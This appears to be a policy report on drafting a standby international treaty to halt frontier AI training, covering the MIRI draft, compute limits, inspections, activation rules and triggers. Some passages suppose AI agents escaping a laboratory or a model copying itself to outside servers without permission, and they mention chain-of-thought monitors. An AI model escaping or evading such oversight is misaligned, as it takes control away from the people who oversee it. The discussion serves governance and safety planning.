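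The American Society of International Law reported that by July 2025, 49 of the court's 125 members had ratified and the prosecutor had not opened any investigations into aggression. The court could not charge Russia's leaders with aggression for invading Ukraine in 2022 because Russia is not a member. In July 2025 the members considered widening the court's jurisdiction but postponed the question to a special session in 2029. In *Outcome of the Special Session*, the campaign group GIPA blames France, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and Japan, among others, for the delay.

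Governments kept an agreed text intact for seven years and then activated it after nine months of talks, without renegotiating the definition of the crime, which is encouraging for a halt. But they had left it unclear whom the text covered, and the reluctant states used their votes on activation to settle the question in their own favour. The drafters of a halt protocol would therefore need to state exactly which countries have to stop, and should be wary of giving a vote on activation to states that have not accepted the duty. The case offers little evidence about how quickly states could act in an emergency, because no emergency forced the decision and no industry had to shut down when it took effect.

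### Proposals for AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, warns that the convention's treatment of national security will probably weaken it, and questions its legitimacy because major AI powers such as China took no part. Villalobos and Maas add that it makes exceptions for private companies and for work on systems before their release. A halt would have to cover both, so it would need a different parent treaty.

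Villalobos and Maas propose a worldwide convention instead. They fear that the United States and its allies will otherwise conclude one treaty on the safety of AI models while China leads poorer countries into another on sharing the benefits. A single convention could cover both subjects in general terms and leave the details to protocols. To keep negotiations on the protocols from stalling, they suggest that the convention list the ones that states must negotiate, perhaps with a time limit for each. Where governments already agree, the convention would impose specific duties at once, with some means of verifying that states fulfil them. It could also reward compliance with access to markets or AI technology.

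Villalobos and Maas give examples of specific duties, including bans on highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead or that people could easily misuse on a large scale. These bans would apply as soon as the convention entered into force. Their proposal does not include a halt that states agree on now and activate later, though such a halt could easily be added to their list of protocols.

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, give examples of what the protocols might cover. Their nine possible subjects are:

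- access to AI tools
- the use of AI for global public goods
- the sharing of economic gains
- public safety
- concentration of power
- manipulation by highly persuasive AI
- military uses
- legitimate decisions about future AI
- worldwide reflection on the possible arrival of human-level or sentient AI

The public safety protocol would be negotiated early. It would sort AI systems into tiers by the danger they pose to the world. Systems with negligible risk would need no common rules, and those with manageable risk would need a licence. Only a joint international laboratory could build systems in the next tier. Nobody could build systems in the highest tier until adequate safety mechanisms existed. A scientific commission would assess the systems, and a political council would set the thresholds between the tiers.

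The highest tier comes close to a standby halt. If the commission found that the next generation of models was much more dangerous than expected, it could move them into the forbidden tier, and every party would then have to stop its companies from building them. Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe such a scenario, in which capabilities advance quickly without reliable controls and even the joint laboratory holds back from training the most powerful models. But they present this as continuous regulation of particular systems and do not set out a general halt with a starting time, a duration and orders for training runs already under way. They also say the monitoring and enforcement procedures need more work.

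Their forbidden tier depends on a judgment of "unacceptable" risk. By contrast, Scholefield and colleagues note that a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge would ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A fixed number is easier to check than a risk judgment, which two rival governments can dispute indefinitely, but the number goes out of date while the judgment stays relevant. A halt protocol could use both, with a figure in an annex to keep the limit clear day to day and a procedure for revising it when the evidence changes.

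### A halt protocol in outline

The convention would state the aims and a general duty to prevent the loss of control of AI, establish a conference of the parties and a technical body, and set the rules for adopting protocols. The halt protocol would separate the duties that apply immediately from those that start out dormant.

| Subject | Duties once the protocol is in force | Duties only after activation |
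|---|---|---|
| Companies | Each state passes a law that lets it order developers to stop | Each state issues the orders within a fixed number of hours |
| Training runs | Developers notify their government of runs above the threshold in the annex | Developers stop those runs and start no new ones |
| Unfinished models | Developers protect the stored files from theft | Developers keep the files sealed and do not resume training |
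| Data centres and chips | States keep registers of large sites and chip stocks | Inspectors check what the listed sites are running |
| Permitted work | The parties agree on a list, such as medical AI and the use of existing models | Anyone doing other work at a covered site must stop |
| Institutions | The technical body meets regularly and runs an annual exercise | It sits continuously and handles complaints |
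| Time limits | The parties update the annex by adjustment | The halt runs for a first fixed period and ends unless they extend it |

The text would also need articles on activation and on how states join, including whether a state can join the protocol without joining the convention. Many duties in the middle column would be useful even if nobody activated the halt, and compliance with them would show whether the parties took the protocol seriously. A government that had not passed the law on stopping companies within a year or two could hardly claim to be ready for a halt.

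### Whether a framework only postpones the hard part

Critics of the method can argue that it lets governments collect praise for a convention while they put off the only part that would restrain them. The record gives this criticism a good deal of support. Besides Kyoto's eleven years, Villalobos and Maas count ten and twenty-one years from when the biodiversity convention entered into force to when two of its protocols did, though the gap for the ozone treaties was only a few months. Villalobos and Maas also concede that a vague AI convention could create the illusion of comprehensive regulation and crowd out better solutions.

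The framework method did not necessarily cause these delays. Villalobos and Maas cite the lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that the need for a framework convention is itself a sign of political stalemate. Governments that could have agreed on strict duties quickly might never have chosen one, so the slow protocols may have been slow because they were harder to agree on. Without the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments probably would not have limited CFCs any sooner, since the United States and the European Community had already failed to agree on a limit. But a framework convention does not resolve a stalemate either. An AI convention without a halt protocol would leave the United States and China with nearly all the hard bargaining still to do.

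Governments could make it harder to postpone the halt protocol by adopting it together with the convention. The 1980 convention on inhumane weapons, such as landmines and incendiary bombs, came with three protocols, and a state had to accept at least two to join. An AI convention could likewise require every state with large data centres to accept the halt protocol. Negotiations would take longer and some governments might refuse to join, but those that joined would at least have agreed on what stopping meant.

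Dormancy is another form of postponement, since a government can accept a duty to halt in the belief that it will never apply. This is part of what makes such a text possible to negotiate. The states that resisted the aggression rules did not have to defeat them in 2010, because they could still narrow them seven years later. The value of a dormant halt protocol therefore depends heavily on who can block its activation.

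## Which terms can be fixed in advance and which must wait

Governments that draft a halt agreement years ahead cannot describe every crisis in which they might activate it. Economists would call such an agreement an incomplete contract. The parties fix the terms they can foresee and agree on how to settle the rest, as a builder and a client might fix the price of a house but leave the depth of the foundations until someone has dug the hole. Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for his work on contracts, stressed the importance of who has the right to decide what the contract leaves open. A government with that right could undo much of what it had conceded elsewhere in a halt agreement.

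Three tests help to sort the terms:

- Does the term depend on facts that only the crisis will reveal?
- Does it favour whoever is ahead at the time?
- Can a body be trusted to fill it in later?

The first test separates definitions, which officials can write without time pressure, from instructions about particular models and companies. The second test follows from Young's veil of uncertainty. A term that will help the leader belongs in the text now if nobody yet knows who the leader will be. If everyone can already see who would gain, it may be better to leave the term open than to let it block the rest of the agreement. The third test depends on knowledge and trust. Washington and Beijing might both let engineers decide how to convert one chip's speed into another's, but they are very unlikely to let engineers decide how many chips China may have.

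### The MIRI draft, article by article

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI, is the fullest text to try these tests on. Its fifteen articles, which come with a commentary, would take effect immediately, but most could equally go in a dormant protocol. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and expect negotiators to move many details into annexes, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to later agreements between each country and the IAEA.

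Under Article I of the draft agreement, each party promises not to build artificial superintelligence and to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. Negotiators can fix this promise now because no crisis would change it. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but no inspector can safely test for that. Article II therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds the agreement's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors only have to measure compute and nobody has to prove what a system might have become.

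Article III makes the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council, which acts only by consensus. A technical body runs the inspections and proposes changes to the limits, and either council member can veto its decisions. Negotiators should fix these voting rules early, because in a crisis each government would know how it wanted to use its votes. The draft leaves the choice of further council members to later negotiation, which seems right, since nobody knows which other countries will have large stocks of chips.

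Article IV of the draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must report it beforehand, with its code and data, and obtain written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Further training of models that existed before the agreement may use up to 10²³ FLOP. The ban is strict, since between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

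A limit on training may not suit every crisis. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that once somebody has trained a dangerous system, controls on training matter less and governments have to restrict inference, the running of finished models. A training ban would not stop AI agents that have already escaped from a laboratory, for example. A standby text could therefore contain separate measures for training, later refinement and inference, and let governments activate the ones they need.

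A training ban also favours the leader in one respect, because the leader can keep using its best model while its rival is barred from building an equal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and thirteen to fourteen if they could not follow the Americans closely. Scher and colleagues nevertheless count giving up the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. A ban would take away both the United States' chance to extend its lead and China's chance to close the gap.

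What happens to a run when no one approves or rejects it matters as much as the numbers. In the draft, either country's inspector can block a medium-sized run by not signing. *Article IV*, a different version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats thirty days' silence from an international agency as approval, although the agency may extend the period. A deadlock therefore stops the run under the draft but lets it proceed under *Article IV*. Negotiators can choose between these rules more calmly before they know whose companies will be waiting for approval.

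Articles V to VII require anyone with more than sixteen Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, or the equivalent, to keep them in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The technical body also tracks new chips from the factory onwards. The duty to declare chips and admit inspectors does not depend on the crisis, so the parties can fix it in advance. They have to settle it themselves, because no expert body could grant itself a right of entry to military sites. They can leave inspection methods for engineers to decide later, since engineers will know more each year.

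Research restrictions are harder to fix in advance. Article VIII restricts work that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and work on better AI chips. Negotiators can't list future discoveries, so the draft names broad categories and lets a research division decide borderline cases. That division would need far more trust than one that counts chips, because its rulings could make a scientist's ordinary work an offence. Negotiators could at least agree on the categories beforehand and publish clear examples of permitted and restricted work.

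Article XV lets a party withdraw after twelve months' notice, compared with ninety days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The departing state must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Governments can agree to this rule while none of them expects to leave, though it is hard to imagine a superpower obeying it. A standby agreement would also need two notice periods, because the year's notice that makes sense while the agreement is dormant would be useless during a ninety-day halt.

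| Term | Depends on the crisis? | Favours whoever is ahead? | Can a body fill it in later? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose (Article I) | No | No | No need | Fix now |
| First parties, council and voting rules (III) | No | Not if each side has a veto | No; the bodies get their powers from these rules | Fix now |
| Duty to declare chips and admit inspectors (V–VII, X) | No | No; the leader has more secrets to lose | No | Fix now |
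| Withdrawal (XV) | No | Hard to tell in advance | No | Fix now |
| Training limits (II, IV) | Partly | Yes, it keeps its best models | Yes, within agreed bounds | Fix now with a revision rule |
| Inspection methods and the size of cluster covered (V, VII) | Partly | Slightly | Yes | Fix now with a revision rule |
| Research restrictions (VIII, IX) | Partly | Yes, it keeps its know-how | Borderline cases only | Fix now with a revision rule |
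| Further council members (III) | Partly | Possibly | Yes, the council | Leave open |
| Runs in progress | Yes | Yes | Details only | Leave open, with a default |
| Exemptions | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Leave open |
| Compensation | Amounts do | Not much | Yes, courts or a claims body | Leave open |
| Shares of permitted compute | Yes | Strongly | Probably not | Leave open |

### How a compute limit ages

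Limits on training compute need a revision rule because algorithms improve. If developers need *g* times less compute each year for the same result, a limit *T* must fall to *T*/*g*^*t* after *t* years to hold AI to the same level of capability. With *g* = 3, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP must fall to a third of that after one year and a ninth after two.

The table applies the formula to the ban in the MIRI draft. The last column shows how long sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that may go unmonitored, would take to reach the new limit. This estimate uses Scher and colleagues' assumption that the chips run at half their top speed in a low-precision format.

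| Yearly gain in efficiency (*g*) | Limit after two years | Time for sixteen H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10²² | 20 days |
| 16 | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

Scher and colleagues take the factor of three from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a likely range of five to fourteen months. That range corresponds to a yearly factor of about 1.8 to 5.3, so a factor of six is just above it. The study measured how well models predicted text and used data up to 2023, so it doesn't capture more recent gains from training models to reason. A factor of sixteen means a halving every three months, which might happen if AI systems did much of the research.

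Efficiency can also jump suddenly, which an average rate doesn't show. Ho and colleagues estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If officials reviewed a compute limit only once a year, it could be badly wrong for months after another such invention.

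The permitted cluster would have to shrink along with the limit. To keep the two-year margin in the first row, the cap of sixteen H100s would have to fall after two years to fewer than two at a factor of three a year, and to about a sixteenth of one at a factor of sixteen. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so at the fastest rate the rules would cover ordinary home computers. This is why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training.

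Those restrictions would not apply while a standby agreement was dormant, so they would not slow the rate at which its limit became outdated. The drafters could make the limit fall automatically, say by a factor of three a year, unless the parties agreed on another figure. If the true factor were six, the limit would be four times too high after two years. If it were 1.8, the limit would be nearly three times too low. Both errors are tolerable, given that a fixed limit might be 36 times too high after the same two years.

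Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a limit at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days without the council's approval. Either superpower could therefore restore the old limit by doing nothing, whereas under an automatic rule inaction would leave the falling limit in place.

Holding capability constant may be the wrong aim. If ten years pass before the halt is activated, a limit tied to the models of 2025 could forbid training that thousands of companies have done harmlessly for years. Article XIII of the draft lets the technical body test newly trained models to see whether the limits still make sense, and those tests could begin before activation.

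Another approach avoids a numerical threshold. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that, for a temporary pause in the United States, the government could require AI companies to use all their compute for inference. Better algorithms would not make this rule obsolete. But companies could use inference to run automated researchers, so the rule would also have to require them to serve outside customers.

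A halt also becomes harder to sustain after it begins, because factories keep making chips. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that have agreed to pause. As compute grows, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, both countries have enough reason to cooperate for 18.9 months. Joint safety research that both can verify extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These figures depend on the example's assumptions and are a poor guide to how long a real halt would last, but the mechanism is plausible and suggests that the agreement should limit chip production. The MIRI draft lets the council set such a limit, so either country could block it. A limit written into the agreement beforehand would need no vote, though it would favour whichever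 country already had more chips.

### Checks that take time to build

Governments can change a number in an agreement overnight, but they cannot compile an inventory of chips that quickly. Scher and colleagues think states could locate the largest data centres within days or weeks, because buildings with more than 100,000 H100s are conspicuous and use a lot of power. They think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

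The draft gives each party 120 days after entry into force to register its clusters and move them into declared facilities. Moving the clusters may take longer than finding them, since somebody may have to build space for the chips. A thirty-day halt would end three months before the first registers were due. Scher and colleagues also consider a staged version, with ten days for sites above 100,000 H100s and another thirty for those above 10,000, but warn that it would give states more opportunities to hide the rest.

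Inspectors would have to be present continuously, because a data centre could pass the 10²⁴ limit between monthly visits. By the draft's arithmetic, sixteen H100s need two years to reach it, so 100,000 of them could do so in about three hours if they worked together perfectly. The IAEA, whose methods the draft borrows, relies on more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. Somebody would have to buy, test and install the equivalent for data centres, and find engineers both countries would admit.

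Mechanisms built into the chips could eventually replace many of these inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a capable state secretly trying to cheat, with weaker versions available in months. They hope owners could retrofit existing chips in another year or two if governments were already tracking the chips.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about acting soon. It describes a plan to place American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading laboratories, where they could read company messages, work logs, code and records of compute use but not change anything. Inspectors could probably check quite specific rules this way, such as a ban on automated AI research. The companies already run the necessary monitoring systems, which removes much of the delay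 over equipment, but governments would still have to recruit the inspectors and give them legal access. The plan would also expose the laboratories' secrets, and inspectors would not find a laboratory that a government had hidden.

If none of this is ready, the draft falls back on requiring owners to turn off any chips whose use inspectors cannot determine. Inspectors can confirm that chips are off far more easily than they can tell training from inference. But with those chips off, everyone loses the use of existing AI models, including the hospitals and companies that rely on them. Preparation therefore makes a halt much less disruptive, and governments are more likely to activate a halt that keeps everyday services running. Under a standby agreement, the 120 days could begin before the halt is activated.

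### Chips that cannot train

The inference-only chips that a group of researchers proposed in October 2026 would take longer still. These chips would restrict certain operations that training requires but running a finished model does not. Designers could also limit the chips to models that had passed a safety test. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by members of the group, adds that owners would phase out their existing chips once enough of the new ones were available.

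The group's plan relies on a narrow supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced machines for printing chips, and one German firm, Zeiss, makes their mirrors. A few governments could therefore control what chip factories produce. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley and one of the researchers, told Nautilus that producing the new chips would take time and that governments would need a plan for existing chips in the meantime. A new chip design usually takes years to reach mass production, so governments could not rely on the new chips to start a halt.

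Fithian also argues that the scale of frontier training makes cheating difficult. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. A cheater would have to divert a similar number of chips for as long while pretending to use them for something else. This is reassuring about a secret attempt to overtake the frontier, but much less so about MIRI's limit, which that many chips could exceed in an afternoon. The Mint article concedes that it may be impossible to detect a single computer training a small model, and says that how long the pause could last depends partly on gains in training efficiency.

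By the three tests, governments could agree now on how to design inference-only chips and how to check that a chip cannot train models. They might also pay for a trial batch. The order to switch production has to wait, and so does the choice of approved models. That choice needs most care for a particularly efficient type of chip that has one model's weights permanently built in. If the model later proved dangerous, its owners could not correct it without replacing the chip. The Mint article notes that such chips already exist but that frontier models go out of date too quickly for them to be very attractive. A long halt would remove that problem, so companies might invest in these chips once they believed a halt was likely.

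### What probably has to wait

Nobody can know in advance which training runs will be under way when the halt is activated, or how far along they will be. Developers save copies of a model regularly during training, so most could stop at the latest copy without losing much work. But stopping would be unfair to a company with a week of training left if a rival had finished its model the week before and could keep it. The MIRI draft lets developers use up to 10²³ FLOP on models that existed before the agreement, but leaves it unclear whether a half-trained model counts as one. A standby text could make stopping the default and let the two governments agree on exceptions afterwards. If they had to agree on the exceptions first, every company would ask for one while its run continued.

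The right exemptions depend on what went wrong. The draft mentions medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations as possible cases, and its technical body may approve them unless a council member objects. The version on the book's website requires approval by two-thirds of the council. With only two members, both must agree, but once a third joins, two could outvote either the United States or China. A list of likely exemptions would save time, provided governments could strike items off it. After an accident with an AI system that designs proteins, they might be least willing to exempt medical research.

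Governments could agree in advance on who hears compensation claims and what kinds of loss count, but not on the amounts, which depend on prices that change quickly. The US government can take private property for public use and must pay the owners under the Fifth Amendment. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could use this power to bring chips into monitored facilities. Their draft lets owners keep their chips, however, and the main loss from a short halt would be income from the work it prevented, which courts might not treat as a taking.

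The division of permitted compute is the hardest term to settle in advance. Equal shares would favour China, which according to Fithian has less AI hardware in total than OpenAI alone. Shares proportional to current stocks would favour the United States. Both sides can already see who would gain from each rule, and neither would readily let a technical body decide. For a first halt of thirty or ninety days, the parties could leave existing chips with their owners and postpone the question, but in a halt lasting years, the side with fewer chips would not accept that for long.

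### Objections to the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments show no willingness to sign such an agreement, but argue that leaders would act if they understood the risk. They propose starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages. MIRI adds that political will often appears suddenly. History has examples of this, but many proposed treaties never won the support they needed. The lack of political will is less of an objection to a standby agreement, which would start out dormant.

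A second objection is that chip registers, monitored training and files on researchers would be useful to an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This reply will not persuade anyone who doubts that superintelligence is near. A standby agreement can partly answer the objection by registering chips from the start but leaving the measures that track people dormant.

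The draft also leaves the world's AI chips intact, so a country that openly broke the agreement could start training at once. Destroying the chips and the chip factories might lengthen this breakout time to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided that continued use of AI was worth the added risk, given good monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules. Inference-only chips are meant to lengthen the breakout time while preserving existing AI services, so they may be a better basis for a lasting halt.

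The research ban is the hardest part to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that inspectors cannot rule out progress in secret data centres, because they can examine only the chips they monitor. An AI model that does research needs relatively few chips, so inspectors could be confident only if they monitored almost all chips. Scher and colleagues would also interview researchers, follow their employment and offer asylum to whistleblowers. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make this feasible. These measures would become less effective as AI systems take over the research, because a secret project would need fewer people who might talk. Their judgment that models could not yet substantially advance such research dates from August 2025, and the figures Anthropic published this June make it harder to rely on.

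A more basic flaw is that a challenge inspection, which a party can request at short notice when it suspects cheating, requires the council's consensus. The council begins with two members, the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft takes as its model, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it within twelve hours. The draft by Scher and colleagues would still rely on permanent inspectors at declared sites and both countries' intelligence agencies, but neither gives anyone the right to enter an undeclared building. A standby agreement should keep the convention's default, with a fixed number of inspections a year that the other side cannot refuse. The draft's existing maximum of twenty a year in each country would be suitable.

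Article XII is probably the hardest part for governments to sign. It allows a party with credible evidence of a forbidden project to sabotage or bomb the facility as a last resort, even in another member state, and the other parties promise not to treat this as aggression. Scher and colleagues argue that states would do this anyway if they felt threatened enough, and that stating the conditions openly deters cheating and limits abuse. But two nuclear powers would have to accept in advance that each may strike the other's data centres. A standby agreement could leave the clause out, since the UN Charter already recognises a right of self-defence. Governments that disagree about when such attacks are justified might still agree on how to count chips.

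## How a dormant halt would be switched on and off

The rule for activating a dormant halt largely determines who holds power under the agreement. Drafters can choose from four kinds of rule. The halt can start automatically when a measurement crosses an agreed threshold. Its activation can be left to a vote, as the International Criminal Court's members did with the rules on aggression. Any one party can be allowed to activate it by demanding it, or the agreement can require a joint decision by named leaders, such as the American and Chinese presidents.

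| Kind of activation | Who can block it | Who can abuse it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, on a measured threshold | Nobody formally; in practice, whoever takes the measurement | A developer that keeps its reading just short of the threshold | Hours after the reading, if everyone trusts it |
| Vote of a body | Any member with a veto, or enough members to defeat the motion | A majority that wants to hold back the leader | Days if members can meet at once, months if they reopen the terms |
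| Demand by any one party | Nobody | A party that is behind, or that expects a rival's breakthrough | Hours, or a notice period set in the text |
| Joint decision of named leaders | Either leader | A leader who trades consent for concessions on other subjects | Hours if both are convinced, otherwise never |

American stock exchanges automatically stop trading for fifteen minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, which happened four times in March 2020. Traders accept this because everyone can see the index and a fifteen-minute halt costs them little. AI has no comparable public measure of danger, and a halt to frontier training would cost far more.

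If the United States and China are the only parties, a vote is the same as activation on demand if one vote is enough, and the same as a joint decision if both are needed. A third member would make voting a distinct option, but neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let others outvote it on its own industry.

Letting any party activate the halt on demand would be fast but would invite abuse. A government whose laboratories are behind could call a halt the week before its rival finishes a training run. Drafters could limit the damage by allowing each party one call a year and capping each halt at thirty days. In a two-party agreement, unilateral calls could then stop work for at most sixty days a year. The caller would have to stop too, which would discourage frivolous calls, though a country that is behind has less to lose.

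### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

The best-known example of activation on demand is the "snapback" of United Nations sanctions on Iran. In July 2015, Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 and lifted its earlier sanctions. Western governments feared that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China would veto new ones. The negotiators therefore reversed the question on which the Council would vote:

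1. Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was a significant breach.
2. The complaint started a 30-day clock.
3. The Council would vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
4. If the Council had not adopted that resolution when the 30 days ended, the old sanctions returned automatically.

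A Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. Russia and China could have vetoed new sanctions, but under this procedure a veto could only defeat the resolution that would have spared Iran from sanctions. Britain, France and the United States could each make a complaint and then veto any resolution to block the sanctions.

Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September, four members voted for the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained, so it failed without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received only four votes. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, New York time.

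Russia and China rejected the result, arguing that the three European governments' complaint had no legal effect because they had not kept their own side of the deal and had skipped its dispute procedure. On 18 October, Resolution 2231's original expiry date, Russia and China joined Iran in telling the UN that the resolution had expired and that no sanctions remained, although the European Union had already restored its own sanctions.

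An earlier attempt to restore the sanctions, in August 2020, had failed more completely. The United States submitted a complaint two years after leaving the deal, and thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected that it was no longer a participant. When it declared the sanctions restored, almost every other government ignored the declaration.

Reversing the vote got around the veto, but no voting rule can make a government accept that the procedure was valid. Sanctions can still hurt a country if only some states enforce them, but a halt that Washington activates and Beijing rejects would bind only American companies. Washington would probably end it within days.

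Much of the legal argument in both years was about who could complain and what they had to do first. Drafters of a halt could avoid some of this by naming the parties that may activate it, saying when they lose that right, and requiring no steps before activation. Arbitrators could rule within a week on whether a notice was valid, while the halt continued. None of this would help if the objecting government did not want to stop.

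Thirty days' notice before a halt would also be a mistake, because developers could use the month to finish whatever they were training. It would be safer to stop at once and use the thirty days to decide whether the halt should continue. The right to call a halt should not expire on a fixed date either. The Europeans had to use snapback before 18 October 2025 or lose it, and a government facing a similar deadline might call a halt on weak evidence.

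### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would leave activation to technical bodies. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the compute threshold, so the treaty would not specify one. Ideally, the treaty would cover military as well as civilian models. Unlike some other proposals, it would not exempt an international research laboratory.

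The institutes or other public bodies would evaluate each model above the threshold during its development, with access to its inner workings. They would also try to make it misbehave, which is known as red-teaming. They could require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below set limits. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk of misuse, loss of control or other malfunction, the governments would have to ensure that its development paused.

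Scholefield and colleagues say the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but their proposal requires a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. If tests are inconclusive, the developer could claim a right to continue while the institute claims a right to refuse. Inconclusive results are likely because rewording a prompt can significantly change a model's score. Britain's institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

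It is also unclear whose institute would decide. Scholefield and colleagues report a concern that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, and would have to accept each other's results. China would then have to trust an American finding that no American model needed to stop. The pause would apply only to the model that failed. For a general halt, drafters would have to add a clause stopping all training above the threshold if any model fails.

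### Tests, automation and incidents

Tests for dangerous capabilities can give the earliest warning, but their results are hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers hard biology questions may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti would first work out what evidence would persuade policymakers, then design a test to produce it, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with the model's help. Such a trial would be a convincing trigger for a halt, but would probably take too long in a fast-moving crisis.

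Miotti and Wasil would make developers provide evidence that a model is safe, so inconclusive tests would stop development. Ideally, developers would have to show that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions, but Miotti and Wasil concede that this is not yet possible.

A trigger based on the automation of AI research would address the danger that AI systems improve themselves faster than people can supervise them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) supports a limit of this kind, though not a general halt. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)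 quotes him as still calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Regulators would have to define "much more capable", and a trigger for a halt would require measuring how much of the research AI systems do. Even a developer may find that share hard to judge. OpenAI's progress in the first stage of training accelerated steeply in 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation. An outsider would struggle to check that explanation, and a company facing a halt would have a reason to understate AI's contribution.

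A serious incident would be harder to dismiss as a trigger. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that people may respond only to concrete harm, so they want companies to report incidents. The agreement would have to specify a kind of incident, such as a model copying itself to outside servers without permission, because the number of reports would not be a usable trigger. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites a database that lists 370 AI incidents for 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Finke warns that someone who wanted to keep limits in place could deliberately cause incidents, and someone who wanted to activate a halt could do the same. This trigger would also come late, after some harm had occurred.

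### OpenAI's perplexity thresholds

OpenAI wants to base limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist argued for this in a 22 November essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Researchers then test it on unseen text and record the probability *p* it gave to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, so lower scores are better. A score of 0.99 means the geometric mean of those probabilities was about 37 percent, and 0.69 means it was about 50 percent.

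Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code. According to The Free Press Journal, a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know which. Exame notes he is not proposing that range as the limit.

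OpenAI took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. A News reported that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped write it. Under its proposal, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, which would rely on perplexity and other evaluations. The criteria for passing the first would focus on how well people can monitor a model.

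One milestone Pachocki has in mind is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. OpenAI has not given a value for the first threshold. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Pachocki's essay also leaves open exactly what the milestone is, how to measure it and who would verify it.

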